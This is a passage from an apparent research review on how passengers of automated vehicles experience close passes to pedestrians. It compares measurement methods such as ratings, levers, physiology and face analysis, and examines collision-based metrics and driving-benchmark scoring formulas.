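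Researchers can ask people how uncomfortable they were instead of inferring it from their driving. In *Modelling discomfort*, Boda, Dozza and colleagues (2020) had 91 people drive repeatedly through an intersection, 47 in a simulator and 44 on a test track, while a cyclist came from the right. After each run, the drivers rated their discomfort from 1 to 7.

Discomfort ratings were higher when the car had less time left to reach the intersection as the cyclist came into view. Each one-second reduction in that time slightly more than doubled the odds of a higher rating. The time left predicted the ratings about as well as a model that used the car's speed, the bicycle's speed and the cyclist's position.

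Drivers differed widely in sensitivity. By the model's estimates, a driver one standard deviation more sensitive than average gave the ratings an average driver would have given with about two and a half seconds less warning. Even when Boda and colleagues fitted the model to 11 of a person's 12 ratings, its prediction of the remaining one was exactly right less than half the time, though it was usually within a point.

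A single rating at the end of a run combines every source of discomfort over the whole run. Boda and colleagues asked follow-up questions so they could discard ratings that reflected motion sickness or the stress of being watched. They had no similar way to remove perceived risk, and no reason to, because they started from a theory that treats a driver's discomfort as much the same thing as a feeling of risk. Their ratings therefore can't show whether discomfort and perceived risk differ.

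Scales also vary from one laboratory to the next. *Measuring Passengers' Comfort and Perceived Safety in Automated Driving* (Peng, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2025) gives examples with 5, 11 and 100 points and different labels at the ends, which makes results hard to compare. Longer questionnaires can measure the components of comfort separately, but none has become standard for automated vehicles, and passengers cannot answer 32 questions during an event as brief as a pedestrian walking past.

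### Levers, triggers and knobs

Passengers can report their unease throughout a ride, without interrupting it, by pressing a control harder as they grow more uneasy. The Nantes group showed in *A pilot study on the dynamics of online risk assessment* that both the timing of the car's avoidance and the clearance it left affect felt risk. The group also tried to predict that risk from moment to moment, treating each approaching pedestrian as an impulse that makes the passenger's sense of risk rise and then fall. The model worked for isolated manoeuvres but couldn't account for the differences between the 27 participants.

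In 2021 the same group reported a more detailed experiment in which 20 people sat in front of three screens, with no car body around them. The simulated car drove at 30 km/h down a wide street and steered round 32 pedestrians, one every 25 seconds. The researchers varied the clearance (0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m) and how late the car began to steer, from 3.5 to 2.0 seconds before it would have hit the pedestrian. Participants moved a control on their lap to show how much risk of a collision they felt.

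Participants felt little risk when the car steered away at least 3 seconds ahead and left at least 1 m of clearance. They felt moderate risk when it waited until 2.5 seconds or left only 0.5 m, and the most when it waited until 2 seconds. Timing mattered more than clearance. A smaller gap increased the total risk they felt over a manoeuvre, but the evidence that it raised the peak was inconclusive. Perhaps the risk feels greatest before the car has moved over, when the passenger can't yet tell how wide the gap will be.

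The simulator could produce realistic steering for the latest start, 2 seconds, only with the 0.5 m gap, so the experiment can't show whether a wider gap would have helped with that start. The missing car body may also have weakened the effect of clearance, because participants had to guess the car's width to judge the gap.

The group chose 30 km/h because slower manoeuvres had produced very little perceived risk in preliminary tests. In the 2018 virtual-reality study, participants responded "stop" on two thirds of the passes a car made at 7.5 km/h and a distance of 0.2 m. This contrast could support the view that proximity discomfort is separate from perceived risk, since people objected at a speed where they seem to feel hardly any risk. But the 2018 car also held its line and passed much closer than the Nantes car, which steered round everyone it met, and the 2018 study's headset may be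 more convincing than the three screens used in Nantes.

#### The same people a year later

Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026) tested how far such readings reflect a person's lasting traits in *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*. At Chemnitz University of Technology, 28 people aged 20 to 72 took two automated rides in a simulator and came back a year later for two more. They used a lever to rate their discomfort from 0 to 100. In one ride, the vehicle approached a slower truck three times on a straight road. The other was an 8 km city drive with 11 situations that the researchers expected to be uncomfortable.

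Largely the same people reported the most discomfort a year later. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if everyone had kept the same rank, was 0.82 between the two truck rides and 0.71 between the two city rides. Across all pairs of rides, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.82.

However, discomfort reports from the truck ride and the city ride of the first session also correlated at 0.78, although the rides had little in common. The lasting differences between passengers therefore probably reflect a general tendency to report discomfort rather than reactions to particular situations. Part of that tendency could be a habit of using the lever. Seven of the 28 passengers never pressed it during the first city ride, and four of those seven didn't press it during the second one either. They may have been comfortable, or they may need to feel more discomfort than others before they report it.

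The lever readings did change with the driving. Discomfort rose sharply in the second year, when the car came within 2.7 m of the truck instead of 9.2 m. The shortest time to contact also fell, from 1.84 to 0.84 seconds, so the rise in discomfort could be due to closeness, the danger of a crash, or both.

Average discomfort in the city ride was almost the same in both years. One short ride is little experience to carry over a year, so discomfort could still be a guess at risk even though a safe first ride did not noticeably reduce it. Beggiato and colleagues think that regular use of an automated car could still make people more comfortable. In none of their 11 city situations did the car pass close to a pedestrian, so it is still unknown how stable proximity discomfort is.

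The worst of the 11 was a set of roadworks on the city highway, where the car had to change lanes with traffic coming from behind. The red traffic lights were second worst. At three of the four lights there was no vehicle in front, so closeness is an unlikely cause. The simulator stood still, so participants didn't feel the braking either. Beggiato and colleagues suggest that passengers weren't sure the car had detected the light, and propose a message saying that it has and is about to slow down. Their explanation is an inference, but it fits better than closeness or motion, and it could easily be tested by giving half the passengers such a message.

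Similarly, a passenger who sees a pedestrian ahead and feels no change in the car's course or speed may wonder whether the car has detected the pedestrian. Steering early would reassure the passenger that it has, which may be one reason timing mattered so much in Nantes.

People who said beforehand that they trusted automated vehicles reported less discomfort, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.53. Women, younger people and cautious drivers tended to report more discomfort. The evidence for these patterns is weak, because only three of the 28 correlations between personal characteristics and discomfort were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two.

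#### The same braking with and without a pedestrian

van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, used a knob that ran from 0 for extremely uncomfortable to 10 for extremely comfortable. Their 32 participants sat on a moving platform at a Siemens site in Leuven, so unlike the participants in Nantes and Chemnitz they felt the car's motion. The car took a right-hand bend and braked for a stop sign, in either a calm or a dynamic style, and sometimes a pedestrian crossed in front of it. The accelerations were identical with and without the pedestrian, apart from a longer wait at the sign.

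The pedestrian made no significant difference to comfort in the calm style, but doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style. The extra drop can't be motion discomfort, because the motion was the same. Van Elburg and colleagues attribute it to the consequences of failing to brake, which are far worse with a person in the road.

The calm rides also count against the view that closeness alone is unpleasant. The car stopped at the same sign in both styles, so the pedestrian presumably crossed about as close to it, yet his presence did not reduce comfort when the car had braked gently. Some participants said they trusted the car more after it had braked for him in good time. This evidence is limited, however, because the car had stopped when he crossed, and a parked car bothered few people in the 2018 study either. Before the last four rides, the researchers falsely told participants that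 the car might now hit the pedestrian, which may have strengthened the link to risk.

#### What a reading of 60 means

With all these controls, nobody knows whether one person's 60 means the same as another's. Isono and colleagues' ten mobility-scooter passengers used the lever so differently that the researchers discarded the exact readings and kept only three levels: no discomfort, discomfort up to that person's own median, and discomfort above it. The Nantes group rescaled each participant's readings, and the Chemnitz group compared ranks. The corrected data can show which situations are worse than others, but the corrections remove most of the information about how much discomfort a given clearance causes.

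People also misunderstand the task or forget about it. In Leuven, one participant misunderstood how the knob worked, and two touched it only at the very end of a ride, if at all. Another remarked that it was normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian, and the researchers excluded him because his ratings were so odd.

### Sweat, heart and eyes

Physiological measurements don't depend on what people choose to report. The most common one is skin conductance. Stress activates the sweat glands, and damp skin conducts electricity better, so two electrodes on the fingers pick up a response within seconds.

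Psychologists distinguish a considered judgement of how likely and how bad an accident would be from a quick feeling of risk that needs no reasoning. The Nantes group recorded skin conductance alongside the hand-held control because it expected the control to capture the judgement and skin conductance to capture the feeling. A passenger might flinch at the car door because of this quick feeling, even if convinced that the car will miss the man. The flinch would then be a response to danger and not to a social intrusion, but telling the passenger how safe the car is might do little to stop it.

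In Nantes, many manoeuvres produced no skin response. The size of the responses depended on how late the car began to steer, and they were largest at 2 seconds. Clearance had no detectable effect of its own. The number of responses followed participants' own risk ratings more closely than it followed timing or clearance. So the two measures are related, but skin conductance missed much of the milder unease that people reported by hand. If discomfort from a close and harmless pass is usually mild, skin conductance may be a poor way to detect it.

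Skin, heart and pupil responses don't identify the cause of discomfort because, as van Elburg and colleagues point out, they are much the same for feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental effort. An earlier project in Chemnitz found wider pupils and less blinking when the car came close to a vehicle ahead or approached a red light, but not in uncomfortable situations that built up slowly. Its skin-conductance results were inconclusive and depended on where the electrodes were. Peng and colleagues add in their 2025 overview that movements of the body and the vehicle disturb the signals, which would be a bigger problem on a real road than in a laboratory.

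Van Elburg and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the knob reading from the preceding five seconds of data. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within one point of the true value in the middle of the scale, with up to two points allowed at the ends.

| Data given to the network | Correct predictions | Average error (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 55.5% | 1.66 |
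| Accelerations of the car | 62.9% | 1.33 |
| Both | 65.1% | 1.35 |
| Both, plus TTC | 60.9% | 1.43 |

They conclude that skin conductance is a promising objective measure of perceived risk. The figures offer only modest support for this, because adding skin conductance to the accelerations raised the share of correct predictions by about two percentage points and made the average error slightly worse. But the comparison unfairly favored the accelerations. Everyone took the same few rides, so the network could use the accelerations to identify the part of the ride and then predict the typical rating for that part. This wouldn't work in a car that took a different route each day, and skin conductance might prove more useful there than these results suggest.

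### Faces

Software that recognises emotions from camera video requires no electrodes and could in principle distinguish fear from effort or nausea. Van Elburg and colleagues tested such software on the condition that had caused the most discomfort, dynamic driving with a pedestrian. The software scored every video frame on seven labels: neutral, happy, sad, angry, disgusted, surprised and afraid.

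Recordings of 24 participants were usable, and 15 of those participants showed no detectable expression. Of the other nine, eight looked happy and four looked surprised, with some showing both expressions. Fear was the rarest label, with 0.19% of the total score, compared with 92% for neutral and 3% for happy. The smiles typically came after the pedestrian had crossed, so they may have been relief. A car that interpreted them as contentment would misclassify its most uncomfortable manoeuvre as comfortable.

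The software is known to have trouble with fear, which it tends to confuse with sadness or surprise. The camera was above the screen, and some participants wore eye-tracking glasses that hid part of the face. But the researchers also watched the recordings and found no visible reactions that the software had missed; most faces didn't move. Of the nine people who reacted, only one reacted as strongly when the same scene was repeated, although the knob readings stayed fairly consistent.

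Earlier work gave similar results. In one simulator study that van Elburg and colleagues review, software classified more than 31,000 images of passengers in critical situations and labelled none as fear. Real roads might produce more expression, since participants in simulators know that nothing can hurt them, but for now a blank face is not evidence that a passenger is comfortable.

### How far to trust virtual reality

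Almost all the evidence on passengers comes from headsets and simulators. These seem to work well for studying drivers' reactions to crossing traffic. The experiment by Boda and colleagues gave similar results in the simulator and on the test track, although different people took part in each. The braking experiments also agree, with 90% of drivers braking for a pedestrian moving at about the same speed by 2.5 seconds on the track and by 2.6 seconds in Toyota's simulator.

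On a screen, people can judge how soon they will reach something from how fast its image grows. A close parallel pass is harder to judge, because people need a good sense of depth and of where the bodywork ends to tell a 0.2 m gap beside the car from a 0.5 m one.

*Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (Howey, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026) directly compared people's reactions to different sideways distances. (AGVs are automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around factories and warehouses.) Ten employees of the forklift maker STILL in Hamburg stood in place while a large AGV drove towards them and steered round them on a tight, medium or wide path. They did this with both the real vehicle and a virtual copy in a headset, and squeezed a trigger when they felt threatened.

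The workers felt slightly less safe in virtual reality. On the tight path, they held the trigger for an average of 6.4 seconds in the headset, compared with 3.8 seconds with the real truck. Their safety ratings over the three paths averaged 0.7 points lower in virtual reality on a five-point scale. They also tended to say that the virtual truck seemed closer and faster. The size of the gap is very uncertain because there were only ten workers and their responses varied widely. The tight path was the worst in both settings, but the trigger times did not rank the other two consistently.

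If headsets also make distances look shorter from inside a car, the 2018 participants were reacting to a gap that seemed even smaller than 0.2 m, and passengers on a real street might object less often. This is very uncertain because the Hamburg workers stood outside the vehicle, in its way, and saw a computer model, while the 2018 participants sat inside and watched a film. The comparison supports using virtual reality to find out which of two very different passes people like less, but it gives little reason to program a car with an exact clearance taken from a headset.

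Three of the workers said they felt less safe in virtual reality even though they knew they were in no real danger. Feeling unsafe evidently doesn't require believing that one could get hurt, so a passenger who is convinced that nothing will happen may still feel uncomfortable. This doesn't show that closeness is unpleasant in itself, though, because the quick feeling of risk could produce the same reaction.

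### Where the instruments agree

The different methods suggest a similar range of clearances. Viewers in the 2018 study objected to most moving passes at 0.2 m and to few at 1.2 m. Nantes passengers felt more risk at 0.5 m than at 1 m or more, provided the car had steered away early. The drivers observed by Rasch and colleagues left average clearances of 0.9 to 2 m, at much higher speeds. The workers studied by Howey and colleagues preferred 1.5 to 2 m, but the researchers defined the paths from the centre of the truck, so the clearance was smaller by half the truck's width. Gaps of half a metre or less bothered people in both passenger experiments that included them. For someone walking alongside the car, most of the discomfort seems to disappear at some distance beyond a metre.

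No single clearance will suit everyone. People differ widely in every experiment that reports individual results, and the Chemnitz retest suggests that these differences last. A clearance chosen to suit the average passenger would leave a sizeable minority uncomfortable ride after ride.

The car's behaviour before the pass also affects comfort. Steering away early reduced felt risk in Nantes, and gentle braking removed the effect of the pedestrian in Leuven. Two passes with the same clearance could therefore feel quite different, and recording only the smallest gap would not show the difference.

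As in the 2018 study, none of these vehicles ran on a learned driving policy. The simulated cars in Nantes and Chemnitz and the truck in Hamburg followed programmed manoeuvres, and the "automated" car in Leuven replayed a human's drive. If a learned policy were less predictable from one pass to the next, passengers could have more reason to doubt whether the vehicle had detected what was around it.

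The agreement between instruments also does not establish that proximity discomfort is separate from perceived risk, since the instruments would also agree if they all measured perceived risk. A better test would have passengers rate both risk and discomfort on the same passes, at several clearances. If discomfort still rose at smaller clearances among passes that they rated equally risky, perceived risk could not fully explain it.

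## What collision-based metrics count

Whether a close pass shows up in a policy's safety record depends on the metric. Some metrics count only contact. Others estimate how soon contact would happen if nobody changed course, or how much room the car needs in case somebody does. These metrics give different results for a car passing an oncoming pedestrian at 15 km/h with 0.2 m of clearance, a pass that drew a "stop" in 66% of responses in the Grenoble study.

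### Four definitions

The simplest metric is the collision rate:

collision rate = number of collisions / amount of driving

A collision rate is the number of collisions per amount of driving, which can be a number of simulated scenes or a distance, such as a million miles. It counts only contact. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* that it treats all collision-free driving alike. A car that kept a wide margin throughout and a car that avoided contact by a fraction of a second both count as zero collisions.

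TTC takes in positions and speeds. For a car heading straight at something, it is:

TTC = gap / closing speed

A car doing 15 km/h towards someone walking at 5 km/h closes about 5.6 m every second, so at a distance of 30 m the TTC is 5.4 seconds. This version leaves out sideways position and would give the same 5.4 seconds for a pedestrian on the far pavement. A two-dimensional version draws a box around each road user and moves both boxes forward at their present speed and direction:

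TTC = the smallest t ≥ 0 at which the two boxes overlap

If the boxes never overlap, TTC is undefined, or infinite. Luo and colleagues also use a variant that moves the boxes along the paths the road users actually took. It needs no assumption of constant speed, but it is still infinite whenever there was no contact.

Post-encroachment time (PET) applies to road users who cross the same patch of road at different times:

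PET = time the second one reaches the patch − time the first one leaves it

If a pedestrian and a car pass through the same patch of road, and the pedestrian leaves it one second before the car arrives, the post-encroachment time (PET) is one second. Engineers can compute PET only afterwards because it uses the actual times of these events. It is undefined when the two paths don't overlap.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules about minimum distances, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-Driving Cars* (2017). Its sideways rule concerns how far two road users could drift towards each other before both of them stopped drifting. Suppose that neither is moving sideways at first. During a response time ρ, each accelerates sideways at a rate a, and then each slows its sideways movement at a rate b. The minimum safe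 distance is:

d = μ + aρ² × (1 + a/b)

Each road user drifts ½aρ² during the response time, reaches a sideways speed of aρ, and travels another (aρ)²/2b before stopping. Adding the two distances and doubling the result for two road users gives the second term. The first term, μ, is a small allowance for ordinary swaying. If either road user is already moving sideways, a longer version of the formula includes that speed.

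The RSS distance always has a value once somebody has chosen ρ, a, b and μ. A small sideways gap breaks the rules only if the distance along the road is also too short, as it is when a pedestrian is level with the car.

### One pass, scored four ways

Suppose the car passes the oncoming pedestrian with 0.2 m of clearance, both moving in straight, parallel lines. The collision count is zero. Time-to-collision (TTC) is undefined because their bounding boxes never overlap, and post-encroachment time (PET) is undefined because their paths share no part of the road. All three results are the same at a clearance of 1.2 m, so these metrics can't distinguish the 0.2 m pass, which most viewers objected to, from the 1.2 m pass, which few minded.

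Now suppose the pedestrian steps sideways towards the car at 1 m/s:

time to contact = clearance / sideways speed

A person moving toward the car's path at 1 m/s reaches it after 0.2 seconds if the clearance is 0.2 m, and after 1.2 seconds if it is 1.2 m. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 1.1 seconds to stop from 15 km/h. It could just stop in time with 1.2 m of clearance, but with 0.2 m the person would hit it before it began to brake.

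A car 4 m long takes about 0.7 seconds to pass the pedestrian. Whether the clearance is 0.2 m or 1.2 m, there is a window of about 0.7 seconds in which he could start a steady sidestep and hit the car if it didn't react. At 1.2 m the window comes earlier, while the car is still approaching, which gives the car time to react. The extra metre also makes small movements harmless, such as a 30 cm stumble that could end in contact at 0.2 m.

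The RSS result depends on the values engineers choose. With invented values of μ = 0.1 m, a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and ρ = 0.5 s, the minimum distance is 0.48 m, so the pass at 0.2 m is too close and the one at 1.2 m is acceptable. Doubling the response time raises the minimum to 1.6 m, and both passes fail. With a = 0.2 m/s², b = 0.8 m/s² and the original response time, the minimum is 0.16 m and both passes are acceptable. Low values like these suit cars in neighbouring lanes, but a person on foot can change direction much more sharply.

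The sideways formula also has no term for the car's forward speed. This fits the Grenoble results for a moving car, which were nearly the same at 7.5 and 15 km/h, but not those for the parked car, which few viewers minded at any distance. An engineer could exempt stationary cars from the rule.

Collision counts, TTC and PET miss this close pass. A collision-based metric that allows for what the pedestrian might do next can register it, depending on which actions its designers assume are possible.

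### How benchmarks combine the terms

Researchers compare learned policies on public benchmarks, which supply driving scenes and a scoring formula. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, collected 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. In the benchmark's closed-loop test, a policy drives a simulated car through recorded scenes, and the simulation follows the consequences of its choices. Each scene gets a score from 0 to 1:

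score = collisions × drivable area × minimum progress × direction × (5 TTC + 5 progress + 4 speed limit + 2 comfort) / 16

The terms in front of the bracket are multipliers, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. The score is zero if the autonomous vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or another vehicle and could be at fault, while hitting a single traffic cone halves the score. Time to collision (TTC) is worth 1 if it stays within a set bound and 0 if it doesn't. Comfort is defined by limits on quantities such as acceleration and jerk.

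NAVSIM tests policies that work from camera images by scoring the four-second plan a policy makes from a recorded scene. *MORE* (2026) gives the formula for the first version of NAVSIM, and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the second. Bench2Drive runs whole routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Its driving score multiplies the share of each route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, then averages the results over all routes (*Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

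| Benchmark | Multipliers | Averaged terms and their weights |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | At-fault collisions, drivable area, minimum progress, driving direction | TTC 5, progress 5, speed limit 4, comfort 2 |
| NAVSIM v1 | At-fault collisions, drivable area | TTC 5, progress 5, comfort 2 |
| NAVSIM v2 | At-fault collisions, drivable area, driving direction, traffic lights | TTC 5, progress 5, lane keeping 2, comfort 2 + 2 |
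| Bench2Drive driving score | Route completion, one penalty factor per infraction | None |

None of these terms scores the clearance to a pedestrian who is not on a collision course. In nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues compute TTC for objects ahead and for crossing traffic, but include objects alongside only when the car is changing lanes or in an intersection. Otherwise, a pedestrian level with the door doesn't count towards TTC, even if he is drifting towards the car.

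Bench2Drive's driving score follows CARLA's official metric, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Under CARLA's standard penalties, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5 and hitting a vehicle multiplies it by 0.6. A car that completes its route with no infraction except hitting one pedestrian scores 50 out of 100. It would score 100 if it had instead passed very close to twenty people without touching any of them. The benchmark reports success rate, comfort and efficiency separately. Success rate is the share of routes completed without a violation, and comfort again means limits on motion. Efficiency compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along the route. A policy that slowed down for pedestrians could score lower on efficiency without scoring higher on any other measure.

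#### The passing term that nuPlan dropped

*nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring close passes by recording the car's speed relative to another road user as a function of the passing distance. It also proposed a separate measure of passing speed for pedestrians and cyclists. The paper called its list of metrics an initial proposal and asked other researchers for suggestions. Neither passing measure is among the scored terms that Karnchanachari and colleagues published three years later.

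The passing measure would have distinguished a fast pass at 0.2 m from a slow one at 1.2 m without predicting a crash. Caesar and colleagues listed it under traffic rule violations, not rider comfort, so they were probably thinking of the safety of the person outside, but it would still have flagged the Grenoble pass.

nuPlan also has an open-loop test, which compares the policy's planned path with the path the human driver took. Since the human driver left some room beside pedestrians, this might seem to protect clearance indirectly. But the bound on the average position error is 8 m, so a difference of one metre beside a pedestrian counts for little or nothing.

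#### Losing points for leaving room

NAVSIM v2 can give a policy a lower score for moving away from a pedestrian. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), its lane-keeping term penalises a car that stays more than 0.5 m from the centre line of its route for 2 seconds, except at intersections. If a policy moves over by a metre for three seconds to give a pedestrian room, it loses the lane-keeping points, and its score for the scene falls from 1 to 0.875 (14/16), assuming everything else is perfect. A policy that holds its line and passes the pedestrian at 0.2 m keeps the full score.

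Cao and colleagues ignore a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one, so that a policy doesn't lose points for sensibly going round an obstacle. A policy that leaves the centre line for a pedestrian therefore loses points only if the human driver didn't do the same.

The collision multiplier should encourage moving over, because hitting the pedestrian would reduce the score to zero. With these numbers, moving over raises the expected score only if the close pass has more than a one in eight chance of ending in a collision. In practice that chance is nearly always zero, because pedestrians in both nuPlan and NAVSIM v2 replay their recorded movements, so a man who walked straight on in the recording does the same in every test, however close the car comes.

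Karnchanachari and colleagues chose replay because pedestrians and cyclists often behave uncooperatively and are hard to model. That is a fair reason, but replay leaves out the unpredictability that makes a small clearance dangerous, so a policy that passes people closely is safer in the benchmark than it would be on a street.

If two versions of a policy differ only in how much room they leave, the one that leaves less can score higher on NAVSIM v2.

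#### Newer versions

More recent benchmarks change the traffic, the thresholds or the summary figures, but they don't add a clearance term. *nuPlan-R* (2025) uses traffic that reacts to the car, and adds the share of scenes in which a policy avoids a score of zero and the share in which it scores above 0.5 on every core measure. *BLUE* (2026) describes Longest6 v2, which applies the Bench2Drive driving score to 36 routes of 1 to 2 km. Longer routes allow more infractions, and the penalties multiply, so hitting two pedestrians would reduce a perfect score to 25.

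*Shift & Drift* (2026) keeps nuPlan's equations but changes the thresholds for scenes that are more crowded and involve more negotiation over shared space than nuPlan's North American recordings. Its developers replayed the human drivers' trips through the scoring software and concluded that the default thresholds would penalise reasonable driving. A clearance term would probably have the same problem. A gap that looks reckless on a wide American street may be normal in a crowded lane, so a benchmark with one fixed threshold would penalise normal driving there.

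Cao and colleagues tested 83 policies and found that a reduced version of their score correlated at 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score. This is useful evidence that their less demanding test can stand in for nuPlan's. But neither score includes passing distance, so even perfect agreement between them would not show that they rank policies as passengers would.

### Metrics that react before contact

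Luo and colleagues developed FutureRisk to distinguish between collision-free drives. It is a neural network that scores a drive from 0 to 1 according to how closely, and for how long, the drive approached an unsafe state. They compared it with older metrics on 1,656 simulated drives, some of which ended in a collision. In a random pair of drives, one with a collision and one without, FutureRisk scored the collision drive as riskier 79% of the time. A two-dimensional TTC did so 69% of the time, PET 67% and RSS 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

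RSS can register a close pass, but it was the worst of these metrics at identifying collisions. Luo and colleagues suggest that its fixed safety margin is too cautious and ignores the scene. A metric that flags many harmless passes gives a safety engineer too many false alarms, but some of those false alarms may be the cases that matter to someone studying how passengers feel. A metric chosen for how well it predicts crashes is therefore likely to be poor at detecting proximity discomfort, if that discomfort really is separate from risk.

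FutureRisk reacts more smoothly than TTC, partly because it varies little overall. Luo and colleagues took a drive that ended in a collision and shifted the car's path sideways in small steps, up to 6 m. The TTC-based score dropped from 1 to 0 between two paths only 2 cm apart, near the point where the vehicles stopped touching. FutureRisk never changed by more than 0.019 from one path to the next, but all its changes added up to only 0.19. Its scores for a collision and for a path that cleared the other vehicle by metres therefore differed by less than a fifth of the scale.

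The network probably wouldn't single out the Grenoble pass either. It learned from examples in which the road users overlapped, or in which one of them braked or swerved unusually hard. A car and a pedestrian who pass each other at constant speed do neither, so the network learns to treat such a pass as safe. It does receive the distance between the road users as an input, and if retrained on passengers' ratings, it might learn to use that distance differently.

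Naidja, Font and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*, use geometry instead of a trained network. They draw an ellipse around each vehicle as its safety zone:

half-length = half the vehicle's length + TTC threshold × speed

half-width = half the vehicle's width + sideways margin

If two zones overlap, the score is the area of the overlap. If they don't, it is the negative of the gap between them, so a larger gap always counts as safer. The result for the whole drive is the score at its worst moment. The score depends on how closely a car passes something, even when their paths are parallel. For example, with a made-up margin of 0.5 m around the car, a pedestrian 0.2 m from the door would be inside the car's zone, and one 1.2 m away would be outside it.

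Naidja and colleagues developed the method for pairs of vehicles, and their sideways margin keeps the car centred in its lane. Applying the method to pedestrians would require a new margin. Crash data and passengers' reactions might give different values for it.

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness of measuring distance alone when setting rewards for reinforcement learning. A pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping into the road can be equally far from the car but call for completely different responses. A policy that lost points for every nearby person would crawl along any street with a busy pavement. This is a convincing argument about safety, but whether it also holds for discomfort depends on what causes the discomfort. If closeness itself is unpleasant, the two pedestrians should bother a passenger about equally, but if passengers are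 judging danger, the one stepping out should bother them much more.

### Waymo's crash record

The strongest case for counting collisions comes from data from real roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the same distance. They were also in 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers.

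The human figures come from police reports of crashes on the kinds of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, and are weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It also counts crashes its cars did not cause, so its figure covers more than the at-fault collisions that nuPlan penalises.

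Hundreds of people escaped injury, and no measure of comfort shows a comparable benefit. Injuries are also much easier to count than feelings. Outsiders can check the crash reports, the same definition applies to human drivers, and nobody has to interpret a comfort rating of 60. A developer who had to choose between counting injuries and surveying passengers should count injuries.

A rider is very unlikely to be in a crash in which anyone gets hurt. At 0.67 such crashes per million miles, someone who rode five miles every day would expect to be in one about every 800 years. Because almost every ride is free of crashes, a crash rate can't show whether a ride was pleasant or made the passenger flinch at every corner.

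Close passes are never counted in these statistics. Police data leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so Waymo excludes crashes with no contact to its own car to keep the comparison fair. If a pedestrian jumped away from a Waymo car and fell, the injury would not count. The injury figure is also not specific to riders, because it includes crashes that hurt anyone involved, inside or outside the car.

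The pedestrian figure gives a hint about clearance. If a person 0.2 m away stumbles towards a car, no braking system can react in time. A fleet that regularly passed people that closely in busy cities would probably have injured more than seven of them in 271 million miles, so Waymo's cars presumably leave more room most of the time. This inference is rough, though. The crash rate can't show whether the usual gap is 0.6 m or 1.2 m, and passengers might well feel differently about the two.

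The crash record also reflects the complete vehicle, including its sensors, software and hardware. It shows that a driverless service can be much safer than human drivers, but it doesn't show how much a learned policy contributes to that safety. It also can't show that another policy with a similar crash rate would leave pedestrians as much space.

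## Models of perceived risk

Time-to-collision and collision counts do not distinguish a pass at 0.2 m from one at 1.2 m, but perhaps only because they measure the wrong kind of risk. A passenger may be allowing for a stumble or a swerve that these metrics leave out. Proximity discomfort could then be just the passenger's estimate of a collision's likelihood and severity. If so, an engineer with a good model of that estimate could train a policy on it without a separate comfort term.

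Researchers at Delft University of Technology and elsewhere have written models of perceived risk as formulas, which makes it possible to check what the models predict for a close pass.

### Summala's safety margins

In 2005 the traffic psychologist Summala, in *Towards understanding driving behaviour and safety efforts*, combined two older ideas. One was that drivers control their driving by monitoring a feeling, such as tension or risk. The other was that they keep a safety margin, in space or time, between the car and anything it might hit. In his "multiple comfort model", drivers try to keep several factors within a comfort zone, and safety margins are one of them. Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, list four factors from a later version of the theory:

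- safety margins to road edges, obstacles and other vehicles
- the vehicle–road system, meaning accelerations and the shape of the road
- obeying traffic rules
- making good progress on the trip

So in Summala's theory, closeness is unpleasant because it uses up a safety margin, but comfort as a whole involves more than risk.

In Summala's theory, drivers normally feel no risk and begin to feel it only when they breach a margin, so extra clearance should stop helping once the margin is wide enough. The psychologist Ray Fuller instead argued that drivers always feel some risk and keep it within a preferred range. If he is right, each extra 10 cm of clearance might help a little.

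In 2007, Summala cited Hall's work on personal space, but safety margins apply to objects such as lamp posts as well as to people. He also stressed that drivers largely control how difficult their task is, for example by slowing down. A passenger in an automated car can't do this, so a breached margin stays breached until the car responds.

### The driver's risk field

In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) developed a formula for perceived risk. They started from an older definition, the subjective probability of an event multiplied by its consequence.

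The model divides the road ahead into a grid. Each square has a cost, which says how bad it would be for the car to be there, and a value z, which represents the driver's belief that the car could end up there within the next few seconds. Perceived risk is the sum over all squares:

perceived risk = Σ cost × z

On a straight road, with s the distance ahead and y the sideways distance from the car's centre line:

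z = a × exp(−y² / (2σ²))

a = p × (s − v × t)²

σ = m × s + c

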